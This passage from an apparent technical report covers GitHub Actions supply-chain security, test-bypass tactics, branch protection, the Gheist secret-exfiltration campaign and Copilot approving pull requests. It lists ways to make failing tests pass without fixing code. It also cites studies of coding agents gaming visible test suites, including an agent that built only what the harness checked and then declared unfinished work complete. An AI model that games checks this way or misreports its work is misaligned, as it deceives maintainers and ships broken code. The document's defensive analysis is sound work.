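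A third gap is that GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository, so a workflow can request a stranger's commit under a trusted name. The attacker used this for the malicious Trivy release. They changed the hash after `actions/checkout` in Trivy's release workflow to a commit that GitHub's maintainers had never accepted, and the line still appeared to call GitHub's own action. The attacker needed write access to Trivy's repository to make that edit, but someone could propose a similar one in a pull request.

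A reviewer can hardly spot this by eye, because one 40-character hash looks much like another and the version comment beside it can be wrong. GitHub advises checking that the hash comes from the action's repository, not a fork. GitHub shows a warning on a commit's page when the commit belongs to no branch of the repository.

Finally, pinning does not help if the code already contained a flaw or a backdoor when the maintainer chose it. Someone who reacted to the news about Trivy by pinning the commit the tag pointed to that evening would have kept running the compromised code until they changed the pin.

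### Lockfiles

Programmers solved a similar problem for software libraries years ago with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library a project uses, including the ones its libraries depend on. GitHub Actions had no equivalent until October 2026. In its March roadmap, GitHub conceded that hashes are hard to manage at scale and leave nested actions "opaque". It planned to put the lock data inside each workflow file but later chose a separate file. On 28 October, GitHub made lockfiles generally available for its Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans (GitHub, 2026).

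A maintainer runs an extension to GitHub's command-line tool. The extension looks up every action in the workflow and writes the results to `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. The workflow can then use readable tags again. The checkout step in the earlier examples would become `uses: actions/checkout@v4.1.7`, and the lockfile would contain an entry like this.

```yaml
dependencies:
  'actions/checkout@v4.1.7':
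    ref: 'v4.1.7'
    commit: 'sha1-692973e3d937129bcbf40652eb9f2f61becf3332'
    owner_id: 44036562
    repo_id: 197814629
```

The two numbers identify the action's owner and repository, which helps GitHub detect if someone deletes the repository and another person creates a new one under the same name. A separate list in the file shows which workflows use which actions. According to GitHub (2026), the file also covers reusable workflows and actions called by other actions. Once a workflow is in the lockfile, GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags move.

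A lockfile would protect nobody if the system quietly fell back on the tag whenever the workflow and the lockfile disagreed. *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* (re_taro_, 2026) records a developer's tests of several deliberate mismatches in a trial repository. The results were the same for pushes and pull requests.

| Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|
| The workflow names an action or version that the lockfile lacks | GitHub refuses to start the run |
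| The recorded commit is not in the action's history | the job fails before its first step |
| Someone has edited the record to an older commit of the same action | the job runs the older commit |
| The lockfile has an entry that no workflow uses | no effect |
| The workflow itself is not in the lockfile | GitHub looks up the tag, as before |

The third result is a real weakness. Someone who can edit the lockfile could send a workflow back to an old version with a known flaw, while the workflow file still named the new one. The extension's verification mode caught this mismatch and can run as a CI check. Projects should run it on every pull request, because GitHub doesn't check for the mismatch when the job runs.

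Projects can add workflows to the lockfile one at a time, which makes adoption easier but leaves a new workflow file unprotected until someone adds it. To close this gap, administrators can turn on the Require lockfile policy for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, so that workflows have to use a lockfile. An older rule, available since August 2025 according to GitHub (2025), lets administrators require full commit hashes. Administrators can also block a particular action or version by name, and the block overrides any rule that would allow it. This is a fast way to protect a whole organisation during an attack like the one on tj-actions.

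Lockfiles close some of pinning's gaps but not all of them.

| Threat | Pinned action | Action in a lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves the action's tag | protected | protected |
| Attacker moves the tag of an action that it calls | exposed, unless the action pins it | protected |
| Hash belongs to a commit that exists only in a fork | exposed | probably protected |
| Action downloads an image, library or program that changes | exposed | exposed |
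| Code was already malicious when the maintainer chose it | exposed | exposed |

re_taro_ reports that, under GitHub's documented rule, a recorded commit must belong to the history of the recorded tag or branch. A commit that exists only in a fork would therefore probably fail the check. The experiment used a commit from an entirely different action, so it supports the rule but doesn't test the fork case directly.

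### The fixes that pinned projects miss

The main objection to pinning is that it blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool*, which is about lockfiles for libraries, lists being "stuck on old versions" first among the arguments against them. The objection also applies to actions. Projects that had pinned `actions/checkout` did not automatically receive the protection against running fork code that GitHub added in July 2026.

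Update tools solve most of this problem. GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request when an action has a new version, and now updates the lockfile entry in the same pull request. Renovate supports lockfiles too. The project still receives the fix, some days later, and can test the new version first. This doesn't work if nobody merges the pull requests, and it is much less useful if people merge them without review, although a waiting period still gives those projects some protection.

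The project still runs code with a known flaw for a time, and the danger depends on the flaw. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in an action generally has to find workflows that use the action in a vulnerable way and then get hostile input to each of them. Someone who moves a tag can run their own code in every workflow that refers to it, with no further effort. No study cited here compares how often the two attacks happen, but the difference in effort makes pinning the better choice for any job that holds a secret or a token with write access. For an urgent fix, maintainers can skip the wait and update by hand once they have checked that the release is genuine.

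The case for pinning is weaker for a job with a read-only token and no secrets, where a hijacked action can do less damage. Maintainers of a small project who will never review update requests might also reasonably decide that a major-version tag on an action published by GitHub is safer than a hash they will leave unchanged for years.

### Agents and pinned references

It is hard to tell from the studies described so far how often agents pin the actions they add. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 24% of dedicated actions were pinned, but these were in workflows that run agents, and people may have written many of those workflows. The figures from Ghaleb and from Soualhi and Suleiman cover which files agents changed and what happened to the pull requests, not how the `uses:` lines referred to actions.

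Agents will probably write tags rather than hashes, because models learn from public code, where tags vastly outnumber hashes, and because a tag is easier to write from memory. GitGuardian found a pinned reference in 30% of recent changes to workflows that used `tj-actions/changed-files`, but that probably overstates the share of projects that pin, because those with an update tool change their hashes often. An agent has to look up a hash, and if it invents one, the job will fail. A real hash from an untrusted source is more dangerous. An attacker could put a `uses:` line with the hash of a fork's commit in an issue or a tutorial, and an agent that copied it would appear to be following the best practice of pinning.

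Lockfiles make pinning easier for agents, since they can write an ordinary tag and let the extension find the commit. But the extension records whatever the tag points to at that moment, so an agent that adds an action during an attack will lock in the malicious version. GitHub tells users to review dependencies before locking them, but an agent working alone may skip that step.

An agent that works through the command line may also have to guess why GitHub has refused a run. In re_taro_'s tests, the web page for the run named the missing lockfile entry, but the command-line tool reported only a probable problem with the workflow file. The right repair is to regenerate the lockfile. Unless an administrator had turned on the Require lockfile policy, removing the workflow from the lockfile would also get the job running again, but it would leave the workflow's tags unprotected.

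## How can a pipeline pass when the tests have been skipped or weakened?

An agent whose tests fail can make the job pass without fixing the program. It can edit the workflow file so that the tests don't run or their failures don't count, or it can edit the tests so that they check less. Either way, the pull request shows the same green tick as one with sound tests.

### Tests that never run

Suppose maintainers have made the `test` job from the first example workflow a required check. This table shows what happens when someone changes the workflow so that some or all of the tests don't run or their failures don't count.

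| Change to the workflow | Result on the pull request | Can it merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the job | none, so GitHub keeps waiting for one | no |
| Skip the whole workflow with a path filter, a branch filter or a commit message | "Pending" | no |
| Skip the job with a condition | "Success" | yes |
| Make the job depend on another job, which fails | skipped | possibly |
| Let the test step fail without failing the job | success | yes |
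| Run only some of the tests | success, if those pass | yes |

The results for skipped workflows and jobs come from GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. Oddly, they mean that GitHub blocks the crudest change, deleting the job, but lets someone give the job a condition that is never true.

GitHub gives the example of a workflow that runs only when a pull request changes files in the `scripts` directory. If the workflow's `build` job is required, a pull request that changes only other files waits indefinitely for a result. An agent asked to unblock it could move the path condition from the workflow to the job. GitHub would then skip the job and report success whenever the condition was false, which is what maintainers want for a change to the documentation. But if the condition left out a directory that the build uses, changes to that directory would merge untested.

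By contrast, CircleCI decided not to report skipped jobs to GitHub at all, so that skipping a job can't bypass a required check. It had planned to report them as successes, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. As a result of the decision, a project can't easily require a job that it sometimes skips for good reason.

Dependencies between jobs can also allow a merge after a test fails. Many projects have several test jobs but require only a final job, which waits for the others, to pass before merging. If a test job fails, GitHub skips the final job, and GitHub warns that a job skipped for this reason may not block merging. It recommends the `always()` condition, which makes the final job run whatever the outcome of the earlier jobs. The final job must then check their results, or it will pass even when one of them has failed.

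```yaml
  tests-passed:
    needs: [unit, integration]
    if: ${{ always() }}
    permissions: {}
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    steps:
      - env:
          UNIT: ${{ needs.unit.result }}
          INTEGRATION: ${{ needs.integration.result }}
        run: test "$UNIT" = success && test "$INTEGRATION" = success
```

This job fails if either test job failed, and also if GitHub skipped one.

### Failures that don't count

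Setting `continue-on-error: true` on a step lets the job pass even if that step fails, and setting it on a job lets the workflow run pass even if that job fails. GitHub gives a legitimate example of a project that tests its code on two established versions of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) and on an experimental third, where the maintainers want to see failures without having them stop work. On a project's only test step, the same setting makes the check worthless. The summary job above wouldn't detect the failure, because the test job would still pass.

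A step can also hide a test failure by accident. If it pipes the test program's output through a second command that saves a copy to a file, the default shell on a Linux runner uses only the second command's exit status, so the step can pass even when the tests fail. An agent asked to save the test log could easily introduce this fault. Adding `shell: bash` to the step fixes it because GitHub then turns on `pipefail`, which makes the step fail if either command fails.

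Many projects run their tests on a matrix, a set of combinations such as two operating systems and three versions of Node.js, which makes six jobs. An `exclude` entry removes every combination that contains the values it lists, so an entry that lists only Windows removes three of the six jobs. This is appropriate if the project no longer supports Windows, but it is a bypass if the tests have started to fail there. A summary job that waits for the whole matrix would pass in both cases.

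### Tests that run but check less

Changes to the test files leave the workflow looking normal. For example, a shop's program might have a discount function with this test:

```js
test("takes 10% off a price of 50", () => {
  expect(applyDiscount(50, 10)).toBe(45);
});
```

The second line is an assertion, which compares what the program did with what it should have done. Suppose an agent rewrites the function so that it mistakenly subtracts 10 instead of 10% and returns 40. The test fails, as it should. Any of these changes would make the test pass without fixing the bug.

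| Change | Why the test job passes |
|---|---|
| Call the function but remove the comparison | the function runs without crashing |
| Mark the test as skipped | the test program finishes without a failure |
| Replace the function with a stand-in that returns 45 | the test checks the stand-in |
| Change the expected value to 40 | the test now treats the bug as correct |
| Make the function return 45 for these two inputs | every other price is still wrong |

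A mock is a stand-in for real code or a real service during a test. Mocks are often useful, for example to test a shop without charging a real card, but a test that mocks the code it should check can pass even when that code is broken.

If the shop had decided to switch from percentages to fixed amounts, changing the expected value from 45 to 40 would be correct. A reviewer can't tell a legitimate change from a bypass by reading the test alone. They also have to know what the program is supposed to do and whether anyone asked for that to change.

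### What agents do to tests in real projects

The best evidence from real projects suggests that agents delete tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. It found traces of an agent in 18,375 of them and compared these with the other pull requests in the same project, adjusting for the size of the change.

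Pull requests involving an agent had 0.51 to 0.77 times the odds of deleting tests as those without one, depending on what else they changed. They also had lower odds of modifying existing tests, at 0.70 to 0.76 times, and about one and a half times the odds of adding tests.

These figures cover only merged work, so they would miss an agent that deleted an inconvenient test and had its pull request rejected. They also don't show which deletions were justified. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier research on Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed. A low deletion rate could therefore partly mean that agents leave obsolete tests in place. Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which three coding agents, which work by reacting to failures, did worst on tests that still passed but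 no longer checked the updated behaviour.

None of these studies counts how often agents mark tests as skipped in real pull requests. The tampering screen in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found no added skip markers in 504 steps. That result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional bypasses across the very large number of changes agents now make.

The evidence on mocks is less favourable to agents. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for an agent. They used the commits' listed authors and co-authors to identify 48,563 commits by agents. They then searched the test files for newly added names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

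| | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Of those, commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |

The second row is a share of test commits, although the study's abstract describes it as a share of all commits. Multiplying the two rows shows that about 8% of all commits by agents add mocks, compared with 3% of those by others. In a manual check of 100 commits flagged for adding mocks, 94 had added them.

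The study counts mocks without assessing whether each was needed, so it doesn't show that agents' tests have too many. It also pools commits from different projects, and Milanese and colleagues found that pooling can hide or even reverse a difference between agents and people. The concern is still reasonable, because a mock is convincing only as long as it behaves like the real component. Hora and Robbes note that the two can diverge as the real code changes. The tests then keep passing because the mock still reproduces the old behavior.

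Missing assertions seem even more common at first sight. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 sets of changes to test files from the same AIDev pull requests that Ghaleb studied. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained only weak assertions or none. A weak assertion might check that a result exists but not that it is right.

That headline figure overstates the problem, because a small edit to a test file may add no assertion to a file that already has many. New files are a fairer measure, and among these the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025 and include no comparison with people. In the Java projects, which do have one, agents' new tests were more likely than people's to contain an assertion. The weak assertions may therefore reflect ordinary testing habits as much as anything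 specific to agents.

Existing tests may also pass because they never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) measured this for 4,882 pull requests by agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. They ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests. Only about half of the pull requests that changed testable code also changed tests. For many of these pull requests, a passing result shows at most that the agent didn't break something else.

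### When the agent can run the acceptance tests

An agent that knows which tests its work must pass may build only what they check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's command-line Copilot a working data table written with the web framework React and asked it to recreate the table for another framework, Angular, as a library of reusable parts. A suite of 222 tests checked the result.

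The experiment consisted of 18 runs of the task, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the test suite. In the other 12, it could run the suite and see each test's name and result, but not its code. For six of those 12, the instructions described the suite as "a development aid" and warned the agent not to treat it as the goal.

Without the suite, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With it, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The agent in the other run never used the suite and scored 161.

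Despite the near-perfect scores, seven of the 12 runs had a serious fault. The tests had to run against a demonstration program that was supposed to use the library, but in these runs the agent wrote some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration. The matching parts of the library were missing or unused. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. The same change in a sound Claude run made 12 of the 29 fail. None of the 12 library parts they had judged unused affected the tests when disabled.

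Claude built a fully working library in all three runs that included the warning and in one of the three without it. GPT-5.5 produced the fault in every run in which it used the suite. Claude also wrote no test files of its own in any run with access to the suite, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without it.

The experiment used a single task with an unusual structure, and 18 runs are too few to estimate how often the fault occurs elsewhere. Still, a required check in a pipeline resembles the experiment's test suite because the agent can trigger it repeatedly, see which tests fail and stop when they pass.

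### When the agent writes its own tests

Agents that can't see the acceptance tests have to rely on their own tests, which are poor evidence that their code works. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 programming tasks taken from the histories of real projects. Each task was a feature that grew over two to ten stages. The agent received one stage's requirements at a time and built on its own earlier code. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage but never told the agent the results.

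The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agents' passing tests were almost useless for judging whether the code was right. After a failed stage, they were misleading. Of the 713 later stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

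Hidden tests can be unfair, for instance if they check for something the requirements never mentioned. The researchers looked for this in 60 stages where the agent's tests tried to cover every requirement but the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated the first failed expectation outright in 34 stages, and it followed from the specifications or the existing code in the other 26. The agents had mostly misread a requirement, got the logic wrong or missed a case. An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to build the same misreading into its tests, which then pass.

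The agents ended 367 stages with a failing test. In 321 of these, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it, and they checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 cases. Some of the other dismissals may have been correct. But an agent that has decided a failure isn't its fault can use that to justify skipping the test or tolerating the failure, so a maintainer should ask for the test's result on the starting code before accepting either.

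The agents included current models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed the hidden tests on 68.6% of the stages it appeared to complete successfully. A real pipeline would also run the project's existing tests, which the agents seldom broke once the new feature worked. The weak point is the tests of new behaviour, which the agent often writes itself.

### What this evidence shows about intent

Neither experiment found an agent deliberately sabotaging tests. The failures in FeatureArc look like mistakes and carelessness, since the agents didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. Ma and colleagues argue that their agents weren't cheating either, because the tests were fair and the agents couldn't read them.

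This second case is harder to judge because of what some of the agents wrote. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness (the test suite) can observe". It later declared the library complete, although three of the four parts that the researchers examined were missing. The plan was clearly deliberate, but the records don't show whether the agent understood that it had departed from the request and knowingly misreported its work.

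The distinction affects which remedies are likely to last. If an agent has misunderstood the task, any independent test of the behaviour can expose the error. But an agent that aims for whatever result it can see will tend to satisfy each new visible measure too, so some checks have to be hidden from it.

### Trying the remedies on the discount example

A team can try four automatic checks on the faulty discount function. The first fails the job if fewer tests ran than on the main branch. The second compares coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The third replaces the function with one that does nothing and requires at least one test to fail. The fourth is a hidden test that uses a different price. The table covers a project with no other test of the function.

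| Change that conceals the bug | Test count | Coverage | Broken code | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison removed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Test skipped | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Function replaced by a mock | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Expected value changed to 40 | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Function fitted to the two inputs | missed | sometimes caught | missed | caught |

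Requiring a minimum number of tests is simple, and it guards against a test command that finds no tests and reports no failure. The check has to count the tests that ran, because a count of test files would include skipped tests. But agents tend to add tests, so the total will usually rise whether or not the tests are good. In Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues' *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes 90 test-writing tasks, better models wrote fewer and more precise tests.

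Comparing coverage is more useful if the pipeline measures it on the changed lines, since a large project's overall figure barely moves when one function loses its test. Checking the changed lines would have flagged the many Python pull requests in which existing tests ran none of the new code. However, a test can run a line without checking the result. Banik and colleagues cite research in which coverage was only weakly related to how well tests find faults. They suggest adding a simple CI check that flags new test files without assertions.

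To see whether agents' tests could detect broken code, Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent's tests on working code and again after replacing the code under test with an empty stub. In one task, the stub always returned 0 instead of processing incoming mail. GPT-5.4 had tested a case with nothing left to process, where 0 was the right answer, so its test also passed on the stub. The reference tests failed immediately because they checked that messages had been marked as read, deleted or moved.

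GPT-5.4 completed 44% of the test-writing tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39%, each using its developer's coding tool. A task counted as complete only if the tests detected the stub and covered everything the task required. Newer models would probably do better, since each version of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.7 improved on the one before.

Replacing a function with an empty stub reveals only the weakest tests. Mutation testing is stricter because it introduces many small errors into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. It is also slow. With a three-minute test suite, 200 errors would take ten hours on one runner. Limiting the errors to lines changed in a pull request might leave a dozen, which would take 36 minutes. Neither method checks whether a test's expected value is right. If the expected value is wrongly set to 40, the test still fails when the function is broken,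 so it appears to be sound.

Hidden tests do best in the table, but only because someone included a test for a second price. The test code in *Building to the Test* was also hidden, yet the suite gave near-perfect scores to projects with no working library, because no test used the library separately from the agent's own demonstration. The agents could see the test names and results, which was enough for them to work towards the tests. Maintainers should therefore run hidden tests after the agent has finished and avoid sending back detailed results.

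Hidden tests are also awkward to run. An open-source project would have to keep them in a private repository, and the CI job would need a credential to fetch them. The same job then runs the agent's code, which could read the credential and the tests unless the workflow removes the credential and isolates the tests. Pull requests from forks don't normally receive secrets, so a maintainer would have to start the hidden tests separately for those.

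Of the remedies, reviewing test changes separately handles legitimate ones best. The pipeline can run the main branch's tests against the new code, alongside the pull request's version. This prevents the circularity that Soualhi and Suleiman describe, in which new code has to satisfy only new checks. In the discount example, the old test still expects 45 and fails however the agent weakened the new one, so only the fitted function still passes.

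The old tests will also fail after a deliberate change in behaviour, and sometimes they won't run at all because the code they call has been renamed. A failure therefore doesn't prove there is a fault, but a person should review it, and a rule that blocks the merge can enforce this. The reviewer then has a short list of tests that used to pass and can check whether anyone requested the new behaviour in each case. The list should also include changes to the workflow, the test program's settings and the test command in `package.json`, because these can stop the pipeline from running the old tests.

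## What do branch protection and required status checks stop?

A failing test protects a project only if it prevents the merge. On GitHub, maintainers can block the merge with branch protection, a set of conditions that a change must meet before it enters a chosen branch, usually `main`. They can set the conditions in a branch protection rule or a newer form called a ruleset. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that several rulesets can cover the same branch and GitHub applies the strictest version where they differ. On the free plan, both forms work only in public repositories.

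### The conditions, in order

By default, a new branch protection rule only stops people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Maintainers have to turn on any other protections.

Branch protection usually starts by requiring a pull request. GitHub then refuses commits pushed straight to `main`, so an agent with write access has to put its work on another branch and propose it. This alone doesn't require anyone to review the change, so unless something else prevents it, the agent can open a pull request and merge it immediately.

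Maintainers can require a set number of approvals before a pull request is merged, and GitHub counts only approvals from reviewers with write access. This rule would change the merge process in the many projects that merge agents' work without any outside review, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers read the changes carefully.

An approval can also remain valid after the code changes. Suppose a maintainer approves an agent's pull request, and the agent then pushes a commit that removes a test. The old approval still counts unless the maintainers have turned on the option to dismiss stale approvals. With that option on, GitHub records the diff the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if the diff changes. A milder option requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it. This saves reviewers some repeated work, but GitHub advises dismissing stale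 approvals for teams worried about unapproved content in an approved pull request.

Maintainers can name code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files, in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. They can then require an owner's approval for any pull request that changes those files.

Maintainers can require specific status checks, such as `test`, and GitHub blocks the merge until each one has reported an acceptable result. A result of "skipped" counts as acceptable. By default, the branch must also be up to date with `main`. If that requirement is turned off and a maintainer adds a test after the agent has started its branch, the agent's work can merge without ever running the new test.

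Some users and apps can bypass these protections. A branch protection rule doesn't apply to the repository's administrators unless someone turns on the setting that includes them. Rulesets instead have a bypass list, which can contain roles, teams or GitHub Apps, including an agent's app.

### A pull request can change the test it has to pass

The ordinary `pull_request` trigger uses the pull request's own version of the workflow file, so an agent can change the `test` job to ignore failures. GitHub then runs the edited job, receives a successful result named `test`, and treats the requirement as met. Only a reviewer can then stop the change, and they may not notice one edited line.

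Running the edited file lets a maintainer test a pipeline change, such as a move to a new version of Node.js, before merging it. Switching to `pull_request_target` isn't a safe fix, because a test workflow has to run the pull request's code, and that trigger could expose secrets to that code.

### Protecting the workflow and the test settings

The simplest fix is to give the pipeline's files their own code owners. A shop's `CODEOWNERS` file might look like this.

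```
*               @shop/developers
/tests/         @shop/test-owners
/package.json   @shop/pipeline-owners
/.github/       @shop/pipeline-owners
```

The last matching line decides who owns a file, so a change to a workflow needs approval from `pipeline-owners`. The order is easy to get wrong, and if someone moves the `*` line to the bottom, the developers own every file again.

The list includes `package.json` because that file sets what `npm test` does. The `/.github/` line covers the workflows, the action lockfile and, if the maintainers keep it there, `CODEOWNERS` itself. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends keeping `CODEOWNERS` in that directory and tells maintainers to give the file an owner. GitHub reads the version on the pull request's base branch, so an agent can't remove an owner and escape that owner's review in the same pull request. If the file had no owner, the agent could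 remove the owner's entry in one pull request and escape the review in the next. GitHub also looks in `.github/` before the other permitted locations, so a new file there would override one at the top of the repository.

Small errors in a CODEOWNERS file can turn off its protection without blocking any merges. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. GitHub shows these errors on the file's page in the repository, but someone has to check that page. Even when the file is correct, one owner's approval is enough, and an owner who has to review every routine update to a pinned action may start approving them without reading.

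GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a stricter version, a rule that requires a set number of approvals from up to 15 teams, each responsible for certain files. The rule is stored in the settings, so a pull request can't change it, and it can require two approvals from the pipeline team instead of one. It isn't available for repositories owned by a personal account, because those have no teams.

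Both of these depend on people. An organisation can also keep a workflow in a different repository and require it to pass before a pull request can merge. Changes the pull request makes to the project's own workflows then don't affect the required one. GitHub ignores path and branch filters in a workflow required this way, so nobody can use a filter to skip it.

The required workflow still has to run the pull request's code. If it calls `npm test`, it runs whatever command the pull request has put in `package.json`. To prevent this, it would need to take the command and the old tests from `main`. Only organisations and enterprises can set up the rule. The repository with the required workflow also needs strong protection, because anyone who can change the workflow file can weaken the check for every project that relies on it.

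A status result may also come from somewhere other than the tests, because GitHub lets any person or program with write access set the result of any status check. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that in November 2026 attackers with stolen credentials used a script that forged passing checks to get through branch protection.

Maintainers can stop many forged check results by choosing a GitHub App as the expected source of each required check. GitHub then blocks the merge if the result comes from any other source. This setting doesn't protect against an edited workflow, because GitHub Actions still runs the job and reports the result. A separate testing service configured outside the repository gives better protection, though it may still run a command that the pull request controls.

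A push ruleset acts earlier by refusing commits that touch certain files. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that lets only repository administrators change files in `.github/workflows/`. An agent with its own non-administrator account then can't push a workflow change to any branch, so a person has to do even legitimate pipeline maintenance.

GitHub offers push rulesets only for private and internal repositories on paid plans, which excludes most open-source projects. Push rulesets also protect only the files they list. In the November campaign, the attackers sometimes put their code in ordinary shell scripts that the pipeline already ran, according to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*. A rule covering only the workflow directory would not have blocked those commits.

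These rules don't stop an agent that can bypass them. If a developer with administrator rights gives an agent their personal access token, the agent may inherit the developer's exemption. Maintainers should apply the rules to administrators too, keep the agent's app off every bypass list, and give the agent an account without administrator rights. The last step matters most because an administrator who can't bypass a ruleset can still edit or delete it.

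This table compares four of the fixes against an agent or attacker who has write access but no administrator rights.

| Attempt | Code owners | Required workflow in another repository | Fixed source for the check | Push rule on workflow files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the `test` job in a pull request | an owner must approve | still has to pass | no effect | refused |
| Change the test command in `package.json` | an owner must approve, if the file is listed | no effect if it uses that command | no effect | no effect |
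| Report a false pass with a stolen token | no effect | probably still has to pass | result rejected | no effect |
| Push a new workflow to an unmerged branch | no effect | no effect | no effect | refused |

GitHub also has a rule in public preview that blocks a merge when test coverage falls below a minimum or drops by more than a set amount. The rule would catch some skipped or mocked tests, but it relies on coverage data that the project uploads, and a pull request may be able to change how the pipeline produces that data.

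### Workflows that run without a merge

The bottom row of the table shows the largest gap. Branch protection controls what enters `main`, but a workflow with a `push` trigger can run as soon as someone pushes it to any branch. By the time a reviewer rejects the change, the workflow may already have read the project's secrets.

Attackers exploited this in a campaign called Gheist, which began in September 2026. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, describe a program that used stolen GitHub tokens to create a branch in every repository it could reach and add one workflow file there. The push started the workflow, which wrote the repository's secrets to its log in a form that GitHub's masking didn't recognise. The program downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. The security company Wiz, where both authors work, recovered more than 13,500 of these branches, from more than 850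 accounts.

Reviews and required checks on `main` didn't stop the attackers, because they never needed to merge anything. Narrow token permissions didn't help either. The planted workflow gave its own GITHUB_TOKEN no permissions, because the attackers wanted only the secrets. The secrets left through GitHub, so there was no suspicious address for firewalls to block.

Some settings do apply to unmerged branches. A ruleset that requires signed commits on every branch would probably have blocked Gheist's unsigned commits, though every contributor and agent would then have to sign theirs. Maintainers can also store secrets in an environment, a named deployment target such as production, and limit it to certain branches. That limit is essential because Gheist's program listed the environments it found and requested the secrets of each.

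By default, workflows for GitHub's own agent don't run until a person approves them, which protects secrets at a point where branch protection can't. The approver has to inspect the workflow files and anything they call before pressing "Approve and run workflows", because inspecting them afterwards is too late to protect the secrets.

In March 2026, GitHub added an option to skip this wait for approval so that test results arrive sooner. The option applies to a whole repository. GitHub warns on the settings page that without approval, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

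The option is reasonable if the workflows that run on Copilot's branches have read-only tokens and no valuable secrets, and if the maintainers are sure that Copilot can't add a workflow that has more access. Faster test results are rarely worth the risk in a repository that holds a publishing key.

### Who counts as the second person

GitHub also restricts whose approval counts for Copilot's work. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Without this rule, a developer could request a change and then approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

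The documentation describes this rule only for Copilot. If another company's agent opens a pull request from its own account, GitHub may be unable to identify who requested the work, so that person's approval may count. A team that wants two people involved can require two approvals.

Since 1 September 2026, the second reviewer may not have to be a person, because administrators can let Copilot's reviews count towards the required approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. An enterprise can forbid it, an organisation can allow it for some repositories, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval as it would a person's.

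In every review, Copilot now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment does not affect merging. GitHub presents it as a quick guide to Copilot's judgement and lets administrators decide whether Copilot may also approve the change.

The practical case for the feature is that human reviewers can't keep up, and a compulsory AI review is better than none. Copilot can also review more than it could before August, when GitHub (2026) removed its limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per pull request. GitHub also began giving full automatic reviews to pull requests opened by the Copilot agent, which had previously received more limited ones.

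Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, considers the feature that lets Copilot approve pull requests better built than the headlines suggest, but points out that an AI can now formally give the approval needed for a merge. This affects the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to check a change. Cornelißen therefore advises developers to talk to someone outside their team before turning the feature on. An auditor or customer may have taken "one approval required" to mean that a person had read the code.

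In *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, Smith (2026) likewise calls for guardrails, measurement and accountability. Some organisations, such as the UK Ministry of Justice in its *Copilot code review* guidance, treat Copilot's comments as advice that doesn't replace the existing approval process.

There is also a technical objection, similar to the problem with edited workflows. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the pull request's branch, so a pull request can change the rules Copilot uses to review it. Qodo sells a competing product, but GitInject's tests found the same weakness in other AI reviewers, where instruction files led them to overlook security flaws. Qodo also notes that Copilot's reviews exclude some file types, including those that manage dependencies. These would normally include `package.json`,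 which contains the test command.

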